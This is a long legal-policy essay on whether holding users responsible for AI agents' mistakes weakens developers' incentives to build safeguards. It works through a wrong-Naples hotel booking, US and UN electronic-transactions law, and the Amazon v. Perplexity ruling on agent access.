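# Does holding users responsible for AI agents' actions weaken developers' incentives to build safeguards?

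## Who acts, who answers and what a safeguard is

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that uses other systems to carry out tasks, such as making purchases, sending emails or running code, without a person approving each step. Agents make mistakes, some of which cost money, and the law often treats an agent's actions as the user's own. Lawyers call this attribution. It lets a shop or hotel know who owes it money. But if users pay when agents make mistakes, the companies that build agents may have less reason to prevent those mistakes.

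Suppose a traveller with a flight to Rome asks an agent to book a quiet seaside hotel in Naples for the weekend. The agent books a non-refundable room in Naples, Florida, and the traveller learns of the mistake when the confirmation arrives. This example comes from *AI Concierge Services* (2026), a blog post by the law firm Morgan Lewis for companies that buy or sell such services. *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (Stern and Greenwood, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a customer who needs to be at a conference in Paris, Texas, gets a trip to Paris, France. OpenAI's Dots, personal agents launched in 2026, can already make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

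### The parties

The traveller is the user, the person or business that instructs the agent. The hotel is the counterparty, the other side of the transaction. A model developer trains the underlying AI model, and an agent developer adds instructions, tools and a user interface, though one company may do both. A deployer is a business that uses an agent in its own service or operations, such as a travel site with a booking assistant in its chat window.

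A third party is someone harmed by the agent who has no contract with its user or developer. The Naples story has no third party, but it would have one if the agent, while searching for rooms, sent so many requests to a small guesthouse's website that the site went down for an evening. The guesthouse would lose bookings, though it had never dealt with anyone involved.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
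|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own test results and the traffic through its servers | How the model behaves, including what it refuses and when it stops to ask |
| Agent developer | The user's instruction and the agent's steps | The agent's standing instructions, tools, confirmation screens and default limits |
| Deployer | Its customers' bookings and whatever logs its supplier provides | Which data and tools the agent can reach, and often which actions need approval |
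| User | The instruction and whatever the screen shows | The wording of the task, the available settings, the final yes or no |
| Counterparty (the hotel) | An order with a valid payment | Its cancellation terms, and whether its site admits agents at all |
| Third party (the guesthouse) | The damage | Very little beyond its own defences |

The hotel cannot tell that anything is wrong. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes a similar purchase, in which a user asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 without buying it, and the agent buys it. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task. This is partly because many websites accept an access token, a piece of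 data showing that the user gave an application permission to act. The user may have given that permission weeks earlier, and the later instruction not to buy never leaves the provider's system. *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026), a trade-press report from a banking conference, describes the same problem for banks, which may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised.

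Users see little of how an agent works, considering that they answer for what it does. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, argues that an agent is controlled through its model weights, system prompts (the developer's standing instructions), tools, safety filters and runtime software, and that the user can neither observe nor modify any of these. That seems a little too strong for current products, which give users some settings, although the developer decides which ones. The user's position is weakest when an agent hands parts of a job to other agents. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on tracing fault in AI systems, concludes that if a design stops the user from observing these sub-agents, the user's failure to step in cannot excuse the developer, because that failure was a foreseeable result of the design.

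The companies have blind spots too. As *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out, nobody controls the whole chain from training to use.

### Safeguards and who can install them

A safeguard is any feature that lowers the chance or size of harm. Who can install one depends mostly on where in the agent it sits. *Trustworthy agents*, the AI developer Anthropic's account of how its own products work, divides an agent into four parts: the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it, the tools it can use, and the environment it runs in. The model's developer does any retraining. The agent developer writes the harness, sometimes with the deployer, and users have some say over the tools and environment.

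Refusal is a safeguard built mainly into the model, which developers train to turn down certain tasks, with imperfect results. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report for an agent that could browse and buy, includes a test of high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers. The agent correctly refused 89% of the time. The o3 version of its predecessor, Operator, had scored 98%, so a newer product can do worse on a given safeguard than an older one. The traveller needed an agent with a related habit, stopping to ask which Naples. Refusing would not have helped, because there is nothing wrong with booking a hotel. Anthropic trains its model, Claude, to stop and ask by putting it in ambiguous situations and rewarding it for pausing. In Anthropic's research on how people use agents, Claude checked in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple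 ones.

Confirmation before payment can come from training, from the agent's software, or from both. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, the agent asked first in 91% of the cases where it should have, and in every case that involved completing a financial transaction. OpenAI considered the 91% figure an underestimate. Its current help page, *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, still lists bookings and payments among the actions that need the user's approval. ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature from November 2026, adds a security check. Steele reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026) that the check applies to each purchase. This may change, since Steele also reports that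 OpenAI wants agents to have more control eventually.

A confirmation's value depends on what it shows and how often it appears. A screen reading "Hotel, Naples, two nights, $600" would not have alerted the traveller to the mistake. For non-refundable bookings, Morgan Lewis suggests that the user actively confirm the destination, dates, number of travellers, total price and cancellation terms. Anthropic notes that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts, and its coding product has a mode that presents the whole plan for approval at the start.

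Of the available safeguards, users and deployers have the most control over limits on spending and access, provided that a developer has built the controls. Some providers cap the size of a purchase, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that cuts off or restricts several connections to the web and outside services. For businesses, OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* lists human approval as the default for actions that change data, though whoever sets up the agent can change that default. Users can also improvise limits, and Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a separate browser profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. None of these measures would have caught a purchase for the wrong Naples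 at an ordinary price.

Monitoring means watching what agents do and intervening. Developers can monitor agents across all their users, so they can notice a pattern that no single user would. OpenAI's 2025 agent had automated monitors for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. It also had a "watch mode" that paused the agent on sensitive sites when the user looked away. An action log is a related but weaker safeguard, useful mostly after the agent has acted.

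Undo functions limit the loss after a mistake. An agent developer can add a cancel button or make the agent prefer refundable rates, but can't make the hotel give the money back.

### Three questions about one mistake

Arguments about liability for agents often conflate three separate questions. One is whether the contract binds the user to the counterparty, such as whether the traveller owes the Florida hotel for the room. US electronic-transactions statutes generally let an agent form a binding contract, with an exception for some errors the user had no chance to prevent or correct.

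Another question is who compensates an injured third party. The guesthouse has no contract, so its claim falls under the general law of accidents, and it might sue the user, the deployer, a developer or all of them. A rule could make the traveller pay for the room without also making them compensate the guesthouse for its lost evening.

A separate question is whether the user or the developer finally bears the loss. The traveller may owe the hotel $600 and still be entitled to recover $600 from the developer. Morgan Lewis imagines the hotel blaming the booking platform's data, the platform blaming its AI vendor, and the vendor blaming the platform's configuration or an ambiguous request. PYMNTS reports that a New York enforcement attorney at the banking conference said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Luitel observes that Google's Agent Payments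 Protocol, a technical standard for recording what a user approved, does not settle the question.

The incentive to build safeguards depends mainly on this last allocation. A statute that binds the traveller to the hotel does little to protect the developer if the traveller can then recover the money from the developer. A court order requiring the developer to pay the guesthouse also achieves less than it seems to if the developer's terms let it collect the money from the user.

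A few legal concepts determine who pays. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The traveller would have to show that a careful developer would have done something more, such as comparing the hotel's location with the flight. That can be hard for an outsider to show. Cheong and colleagues argue that, without internal logs, the same bad output might reflect poor testing, recklessness or a deliberate trade-off. Under strict liability, the traveller would have to prove only the harm and its cause, not a lack of care.

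Product liability is a maker's or seller's liability for harm caused by a defective product. It can be strict, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to makers of defective software. An immunity blocks a claim that might otherwise succeed. In the United States, for example, Section 230 shields online services from liability for much of what others post.

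Recourse is the right of someone who has paid for a loss to recover it from another party who helped cause it. The traveller's claim against the developer would be recourse. An indemnity clause, a contract term in which one party promises to cover the other's legal losses, can send the money in the opposite direction. Stern and Greenwood found that many model providers' terms impose one-way indemnities on the companies that build shopping agents with their models, with uncapped liability for certain claims. So even if a law made the agent developer pay, the model developer, the only party able to retrain the model, might pay nothing.

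### The claim as a causal chain

The worry about user liability has three steps: the user pays for the agent's mistakes, so the developer's expected cost from those mistakes falls, so the developer builds fewer safeguards. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a paper on how the EU's AI Act applies to agents, comes close to making this argument. It observes that software providers have in some settings pushed risk management onto end-users, and that doing so can undermine risk management when the people responsible lack practical control. This observation is about software in general, so each step still needs evidence specific to agents.

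Statutes, court rulings and terms of service show who is supposed to pay. For business customers, the terms fairly clearly make that the user's side. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026), a law firm's guide, reports that under many technology agreements the customer bears the risk of what the agent does, because suppliers sell the software "as is" unless the customer negotiates hard. But someone else may end up paying. A developer that quietly refunds every Naples booking bears the loss whatever its terms, and a card issuer may reverse the charge. Refund records, chargebacks and settlements would show who actually pays better than any contract, but companies have little reason to publish them.

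Whether the developer's cost falls depends on what it loses from a mistake besides compensation payments. Travellers who land in the wrong country can switch to another agent, tell their friends or complain to a regulator. If enough of them do, the developer bears much of the loss even without a lawsuit. Economic models of liability specify when such pressure can replace a legal duty to pay. Useful evidence would include insurance premiums, indemnity terms and sales figures after well-publicised failures. The pressure is probably weakest for harm to outsiders such as the guesthouse, which was never a customer and so has no business to take elsewhere.

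The effect on safeguards is the hardest to test. The ideal comparison would follow the same developers before and after a change in liability, or similar developers under different rules. Agents that spend money are so new that most comparisons come from older industries where the rules changed, such as aircraft, medical devices, payment cards and online platforms. AI developers' own conduct is more direct evidence but harder to interpret. For example, ChatGPT asks before it pays, and OpenAI might have designed it that way because it fears lawsuits, wants repeat customers or needs the trust of card companies.

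Counting safeguards can also mislead, because some protect the developer as well as the user. Stern and Greenwood write that a customer who could have corrected an error but didn't has arguably adopted the transaction, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that action logs could help a company show that the user authorised the agent. A rule that leaves losses with users might therefore lead to many confirmation screens and logs, yet still weaken the developer's reason to train a model to clarify ambiguous requests, such as by asking which Naples the traveller meant.

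## What electronic-transactions statutes say about agents and users

In most of the United States, the rule that makes the traveller responsible to the Florida hotel predates AI agents. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a body of state-appointed lawyers who draft model legislation, wrote the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, so that nobody could escape a contract merely because it was electronic. According to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer, every state except New York has enacted it, as has the District of Columbia. The commissioners stress in their preface that the act is not a general contracting statute, and they left most questions of substance to existing law. The act applies only between parties who have agreed, in words or by conduct, to deal electronically.

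### How a program's act becomes the user's

Section 2 of UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records, at least partly "without review or action by an individual". An AI agent that books a hotel room on its own easily fits this definition, as does the hotel's website if it takes the booking without a clerk. The commissioners had simpler programs in mind, such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts from a supplier's within preset limits.

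In an official comment on the definition, the commissioners compared an electronic agent to a tool. As a general rule, they wrote, "the employer of a tool is responsible for the results" because the tool has no will of its own. "Employer" here means user. In the same comment, they allowed for programs that learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and left courts free to read the definition in that light. They didn't explain what would change if courts did so. A court might decide that a learning program's acts are less clearly the user's, or only that such a program still counts as an electronic agent. The second reading seems closer to what the commissioners meant.

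Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing, and so can an electronic agent and a person. The commissioners say the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". The traveller therefore can't avoid the contract by arguing that no person intended to book a room in Florida.

Under section 9, an electronic record, such as a booking request, is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. According to the comment, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent. One example is a computer that issues a purchase order in its owner's name when stock falls to a certain level. But the commissioners wrote that section 9 does not change existing rules on attribution. Its purpose is to keep people from attributing the order to the machine instead of "the person operating or programing the machine".

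That phrase caused little trouble when the business operating a purchasing system also decided how it should behave. With an AI agent, the traveller operates it and the developer programs it. Proskauer illustrates this mismatch with a developer that programs an agent to favour a partner shop over better offers elsewhere. The intention that comes from programming would then be the developer's, and that from use would be the customer's. Proskauer still concludes that UETA seems to place responsibility on users by default, and the commissioners' preface supports this by describing electronic agents as binding "the user of the machine".

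It is probably right to attribute an agent's hotel booking to the traveller, who chose the agent, told it to book and would have slept in the room. Attributing the booking to the developer would give the hotel a contract with a software company that had no use for the room.

Another model statute of the period, the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), was more explicit than UETA. *Spiders and Crawlers and Bots, Oh My*, a paper on contracts that restrict data collection, quotes UCITA's rule that a person who uses an electronic agent of their own choosing "is bound by the operations of the electronic agent". The closest equivalents in UETA are in its preface and comments rather than its operative sections.

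New York's own electronic-signature statute gives electronic records the same force as other records but doesn't mention electronic agents. Proskauer suggests that a New York court might look to UETA for guidance or apply the federal E-SIGN Act (*Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*). Section 7001(h) of E-SIGN bars a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

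Congress didn't define that condition. The definitions in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* cover "electronic agent" and "transaction" but not attribution. E-SIGN therefore removes one objection to the traveller's contract but doesn't establish that the agent's booking is attributable to the traveller. In a UETA state, section 9 of UETA governs attribution, because E-SIGN lets a state's enactment of UETA displace E-SIGN's general rule of validity. Section 9 relies on older law about when one person is responsible for another's acts. New York courts would reach that older law with fewer statutory steps, and probably with the same result for an ordinary booking.

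### Who can undo an agent's mistake

The most promising part of UETA for the traveller is section 10, on errors. Section 10(2) lets an individual avoid the effect of some electronic records that contain errors. The error must have been "made by the individual" while "dealing with the electronic agent of another person", and that agent must have offered no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must tell the other side promptly after learning of the error, take reasonable steps to return or destroy anything received, and not have benefited from it. The parties can't contract out of the rule. A typical case is a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 into a shop's order form and never sees a confirmation page.

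Stern and Greenwood, in their series for Stanford's legal-technology centre, read the rule much more broadly. They say customers can reverse a transaction if their own shopping agent gave them no way to prevent or correct an error, regardless of the provider's disclaimers. A company that offers such an agent therefore has a reason to let customers review purchases before they become final. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the rule similarly and presents confirmation prompts, alerts and purchase limits as responses to it. If this reading is correct, the statute that binds users to their agents' contracts also gives developers a reason to build a safeguard.

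The wording of section 10(2) makes that hard to accept. The traveller meets the later conditions, having learned of the mistake from the confirmation and not used the room. But the agent made the mistake, picking Naples, Florida, when the traveller had asked for Naples and held a ticket to Rome. The commissioners wrote that the section covers only "human error on the part of an individual". They called an electronic agent's own mistake a "system error" and left it to other rules. Also, the electronic agent "of another person" here is the hotel's website. The commissioners explained that the rule encourages safeguards by giving the example of a confirmation screen shown to a person placing an order. They were thinking of online sellers and their customers' mistakes.

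*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), a paper on how agents can prove their authority, likewise describes relief for an individual who makes an error while interacting with an electronic agent that offers no reasonable way to correct it. The narrow reading rests partly on the act's operative text, not only on the explanatory comments. Illinois and Arizona both enacted the words "electronic agent of another person" unchanged in their sections headed *Effect of change or error*.

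The broader reading has some merit, though, because a developer that runs the agent on its own servers could itself be the "other person". The traveller who types an ambiguous request would then have made an error in dealing with the developer's electronic agent. The remedy is difficult to apply, however, because Section 10 concerns errors in a transmission between parties to a transaction, and the individual has to notify the person who received the mistaken record. The developer received the ambiguous request, whereas the hotel received a clear booking. So this argument works fairly well if the developer buys rooms and resells them to travellers, and much less well if it only places orders for them.

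Attribution might also help the traveller. If section 9 makes the agent's acts the traveller's acts, perhaps the agent's errors are also the traveller's errors, made in dealing with the hotel's website. It seems fair that someone who answers for an agent's acts should also get the defences of a person who acted directly. But section 9 attributes acts to a "person", which includes companies, while section 10(2) protects an "individual", and the comment about human error also weighs against this reading.

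Even if a court accepted it, the traveller would escape the booking only if the hotel's site had offered no chance to correct it. A summary page before payment would probably count as such a chance, and the agent may have clicked straight through it. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark that tests how ready merchants' websites are for buying agents, notes that when an agent decides whether to accept a resort's offer, the only record of the terms on display is the agent's own. The traveller and the hotel might therefore disagree about whether the page mentioned Florida, with only the agent's log to settle it.

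Some states have wording that helps the traveller more. Maine's version, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Maine Statutes*, refers to the electronic agent "of a person" and omits "another", so it could include the traveller's own agent. It still requires an error by the individual. A Maryland provision, in PocketLaw's *Electronic error*, protects consumers who create a message they did not intend using a system that lacked a reasonable way to catch the error. It doesn't mention anyone's electronic agent, and a court could perhaps apply it to a message a consumer creates through an AI agent. That is quite close to the rule Stern and Greenwood describe. But the provision is part of Maryland's version of UCITA, which mainly covers software and other digital information, so it may not apply to a hotel room.

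Section 10(2) also gives developers little direct incentive, because the counterparty loses the sale when a customer gets out of a contract. The Florida hotel might have an empty room for the weekend, and UETA gives it no right to collect the $600 from the developer. Reversals would hurt the developer only indirectly, for example if hotels blocked its agent or demanded compensation before accepting its bookings. On the narrow reading, section 10(2) doesn't create even this indirect pressure unless the developer is the seller.

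A developer might still add a confirmation step because its lawyers know of the broader interpretation and prefer not to test it. Stern and Greenwood themselves call the implications of these provisions "largely untested", and legal uncertainty can affect a product's design as much as a clear rule can.

Section 10 covers mistakes by a user's own agent, but less generously. The commissioners gave the example of a buyer who orders 100 widgets but whose own system changes the number to 1,000. If buyer and seller have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, section 10(1) lets a party that followed it escape a mistake that the other party would have caught by following it too. This rule covers both human and machine errors.

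Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* applies the rule to spending limits. If a consumer and a retailer agree on a limit for the consumer's agent and the retailer fails to check it, the consumer may be able to reverse the purchase and recover the excess. The retailer must have agreed to the limit, so the rule does not cover one that the traveller sets in the agent's app, which is an arrangement only with the developer. Payment protocols such as Google's might eventually provide a procedure that shops and customers both accept, but it would need to cover the destination as well as the price to help in the Naples case.

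Without such a procedure, the general law of mistake applies to the traveller under section 10(3). Stern and Greenwood set out the test from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. The mistake must concern a basic assumption of the contract and materially affect the person who made it, and that person must not bear the risk of it. It must also be true either that the other side knew or had reason to know of the mistake, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable (extremely unfair).

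The city is surely a basic assumption of a hotel booking, and a mistake about it is material. Whether the traveller bears the risk is less clear. Stern and Greenwood wonder whether agents' mistakes are so well known that customers accept the risk by using them. The bigger obstacle is that the hotel saw a normal booking and so didn't know about the mistake. In a variation on their Paris example, the agent leaves the French hotel a note that the guest is coming for a conference in Texas. A similar clue, such as asking the Florida hotel about trains from Rome, would give the traveller a much better case. Without one, the traveller probably owes the $600.

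*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues fairly confidently that current e-commerce practice can handle errant purchases, because an agent has to get past log-ins and payment checks on a series of websites. Those checks establish that the customer is real and can pay, so they would not have caught the wrong Naples. A card dispute, which follows separate rules, might still get the traveller's money back.

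### UNCITRAL's model law

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model commercial laws, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) notes that its earlier texts assumed that contracting parties ran their own systems or had someone run them on their behalf. The new law accounts for parties also using systems that other companies design and operate, and over which those parties have little control.

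Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the result was unexpected. The guide recommends identifying the person with the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefits. In the Naples case, the developer had much of the control, but the traveller deployed the agent and stood to benefit from the room. A court applying article 7 would very likely attribute the action to the traveller.

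UNCITRAL is more explicit than UETA's drafters about the limits of attribution. Its guide distinguishes attribution, which identifies the person behind an output, from liability. Attribution usually comes first but does not determine who is liable. The guide also confirms that the model law does not affect any claim a user may have against a service provider over the system's design or operation.

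Article 8, which countries can omit, covers unexpected actions. It starts from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of what the system produces, but makes an exception if the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The exception covers programming errors, outside interference, and systems that work as designed but still produce something surprising. Typing mistakes fall under a separate provision in an older UN convention. This separation weakly supports the narrow reading of UETA's section 10(2). UNCITRAL evidently thought human slips and machine errors needed different rules, but it was not interpreting an American statute.

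If the model law governed the booking, the traveller would probably lose under article 8 too, because the hotel had no reason to suspect anything. The first half of the test concerns what the user could reasonably have expected. According to the guide, information about how a system works may bear on this, though users may not understand that information. If a developer warned its customers that the agent sometimes confuses cities with the same name, the warning might weaken their case against the hotel even if the developer did nothing to fix the problem.

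Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) build on the model law in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, a working draft for the European Law Institute that proposes contract terms for businesses using automated systems. There was less activity around UETA in early 2026. The Uniform Law Commission, as the National Conference now calls itself, announced seven committees in *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)*, none of which concerned electronic agents. Its list of *Study Committees* includes one on state governments' use of AI, but none on UETA.

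### Injured outsiders and claims against the developer

These texts offer little help to the guesthouse whose website went down. UETA applies to electronic records and signatures that relate to a "transaction", and the commissioners limited the term to dealings between two or more people in business, commercial or governmental affairs. They excluded "unilateral or non-transactional actions". Even if an agent's search for rooms counted as the start of a transaction, UETA has no rule on damages for a broken website or lost bookings.

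The comment about tools seems broader, and the guesthouse's lawyer might well quote it against the traveller. But it explains a definition in a statute about electronic transactions, so a court could use it only by analogy. Even then, the comment would not rule out a claim against the developer. UNCITRAL also confined its model law to contracts, though its guide suggests the same concepts may help with other kinds of liability.

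UETA and E-SIGN also leave open whether the traveller can recover the $600 from the developer, neither creating a claim nor barring one. Under section 3 of UETA, a transaction remains subject to other substantive law. E-SIGN likewise preserves other rights and obligations, except requirements that a contract be on paper or carry a handwritten signature. Proskauer expects courts to look mainly to the developer's terms of service, if they are enforceable.

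Under agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, software can't be an agent, but Stern and Greenwood argue that the company operating it might be, as an estate agent is for a house buyer. The company would then have a fiduciary duty, a strict obligation to act in the customer's interests. A court would consider how the customer set up the software and what terms they accepted, among other factors. Stern and Greenwood note that companies may try to avoid this duty by calling themselves independent contractors, though some might accept it to win customers' trust.

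Responsibility may also depend on the agent's technical design. Consumer Reports compares an agent that logs in with the user's own credentials to one that a separate organisation runs under its own identity, with limited permissions from the user. In the second design, the organisation would be the user's legal agent and might owe a duty of reasonable care. If an agent using the user's credentials makes a mistake, it may be unclear who is responsible. Consumer Reports considers this design easier to build but less secure, because the agent has extensive access to the user's accounts. A developer might therefore find that the less secure design is cheaper and also exposes it to fewer claims from its own customers.

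## Court rulings on whether the user or the company acted

*Amazon v. Perplexity* was the first case in which a US federal appeals court applied anti-hacking law to an AI agent. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet that runs on the user's computer. Comet includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can find and buy things on Amazon through the user's own login. The court had to decide whether the user or Perplexity was entering Amazon's computers when the Assistant did this.

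### Amazon v. Perplexity

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a distinctive "user-agent string", the text a browser sends to identify itself, which would have let Amazon detect and block it. In a cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for data security. If Amazon read the terms correctly, a customer whose card details leaked would have had trouble recovering the loss from Perplexity.

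Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute, and its California equivalent. The CFAA provision Amazon used requires a company to show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The CFAA also carries criminal penalties.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial, against Perplexity. According to *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, she barred the company's agents from Amazon's systems and told it to destroy the data they had collected. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 ruling that users' permission did not entitle a company to keep using Facebook's computers after Facebook had refused. Cooley's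 *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) objected that a website's terms perhaps shouldn't override a user's decision to let an agent into their own account. The appeals court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

The judges seemed unsure how to describe the Assistant when they heard the appeal in June. According to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia, one judge suggested that the user might be handing a key to Perplexity, which then enters Amazon's computers. Another asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

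On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which the court read to mean a person, a term that in law includes a company. The court considered the Assistant a tool, however advanced, so it could not be what accessed the computer, which left the user and Perplexity as the candidates. Following the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, the court took "access" to mean entering a computer system, then looked at which machines had communicated with Amazon's.

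Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how data moves between the user's browser, Amazon and Perplexity. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. Perplexity's Assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for the next step, and the Assistant carries them out in the browser. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court thought the clearest description of this process came from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), written for a digital-rights group and several allies. The court concluded that the user had entered Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, while Perplexity had received screenshots and sent instructions.

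Amazon argued that the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed them. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the court did not choose between these descriptions. The Safari comparison seems weak, since Safari doesn't decide what to click next.

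The ruling therefore depended largely on the path the data took. Calling the Assistant a tool would not have settled the case alone, because a company can also use a tool to enter a computer. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court distinguished *Power Ventures* because Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. That rule does not apply to ordinary negligence claims, so this part of the reasoning would not help a developer defend against one.

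The California claim failed for the same reason, though the reasoning is harder to follow here because California's statute also covers a person who *causes* access. A company arguably does that when its server sends a browser the command to open a checkout page. The court acknowledged that the state law was broader but still saw the user as the relevant person.

The court left open whether Perplexity might, on other facts, control the Assistant closely enough to be entering Amazon's computers itself. It also left open whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions "in other contexts, including tort claims". Tort law covers civil wrongs, including negligence, and would govern most claims by injured third parties. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) adds that the court considered only whether Amazon was likely to win, based on an early record, and that the case continues.

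On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal (FindLaw, 2026). *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) says the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. If Amazon can prove that those servers did more than the judges understood, the ruling loses much of its factual basis.

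### Can a developer choose who the actor is?

Law firms quickly turned the decision into design advice. Wilson Sonsini recommends that companies avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents use. Cooley warns that agents carry more risk if they don't use the customer's computer as a relay. So under anti-hacking law in the Ninth Circuit, a developer can probably make the user the legal actor by running the agent in the user's browser and not connecting its own servers directly to the websites.

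Treating the user as the actor takes little control away from the developer. Perplexity's servers still sent the Assistant instructions at each step, and Perplexity could still have changed how the Assistant behaved. The user gained no new ability to make the agent safer.

However, commercial pressure may push the other way. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, notes that agents increasingly run on their providers' machines, such as the virtual computer that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent uses. Customers who want an agent to keep working after they close their laptops will prefer that design, regardless of the legal consequences.

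A browser-based design also protects the developer less if someone sues in tort. If the traveller's agent runs in a local browser and floods the guesthouse's website with requests, the guesthouse might have no hacking claim against the developer but could still allege negligence or trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property, which can include a server). A court hearing the negligence claim would presumably care more about who could have limited the requests than about whose computer relayed them.

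The court's remark about control gives developers a reason to build fewer safeguards. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the internet-law teacher Eric Goldman says that a software provider could become the legal actor by crossing a line that is currently undefined and invisible. Many safeguards are forms of control. A developer that watches every session, blocks certain sites and sometimes overrides the user has more control over its agent than one that leaves it alone, so a cautious lawyer might advise against some of these measures. Judges would probably distinguish stopping an agent from steering it. The August opinion doesn't say so, though EFF, the group whose brief the court praised, notes that receiving information and sending instructions did not give Perplexity enough control to make it the one with access.

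The ruling gives developers no reason to identify their agents either. An honest label is a useful safeguard because a counterparty could use it to slow an agent down or require an extra confirmation. HaystackID, a legal-data company, notes that the judges did not resolve the dispute over Comet's label because it no longer mattered once they had decided that Perplexity was not the one accessing the site.

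### What the ruling means for users

The judges thought they were protecting users. If Perplexity had violated the CFAA, a customer who sent the Assistant shopping might have been an accomplice, and the court doubted that Congress wanted that. But the decision also names the user as the person who accessed Amazon. *Ninth Circuit*, a commentary on the technology-policy blog Techdirt, argues that this shifts liability to users instead of removing it, and that a platform determined to keep agents out now knows to pursue them.

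A customer with a valid account is probably safe from a hacking claim. *Van Buren* held that a police officer who was entitled to search a database did not break the CFAA by searching it for an improper purpose. Wu argues that a shopper's choice of software should likewise make no difference. Breach of contract is the larger risk, since the Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms let Amazon close the accounts of people who use agents in breach of them, which would be a serious penalty for someone with years of orders and stored films. Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that Amazon had closed any accounts over the Assistant.

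So far Amazon seems to prefer dealing with developers. Suing customers one by one would be slow and unpopular. In September 2026 it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Constantin reports that users saw a notice saying the agent's access violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Although the notice went to customers, the block put pressure on Meta because its assistant lost access to a large shop. That pressure doesn't depend on whether the law treats the user or the company as the one who acted.

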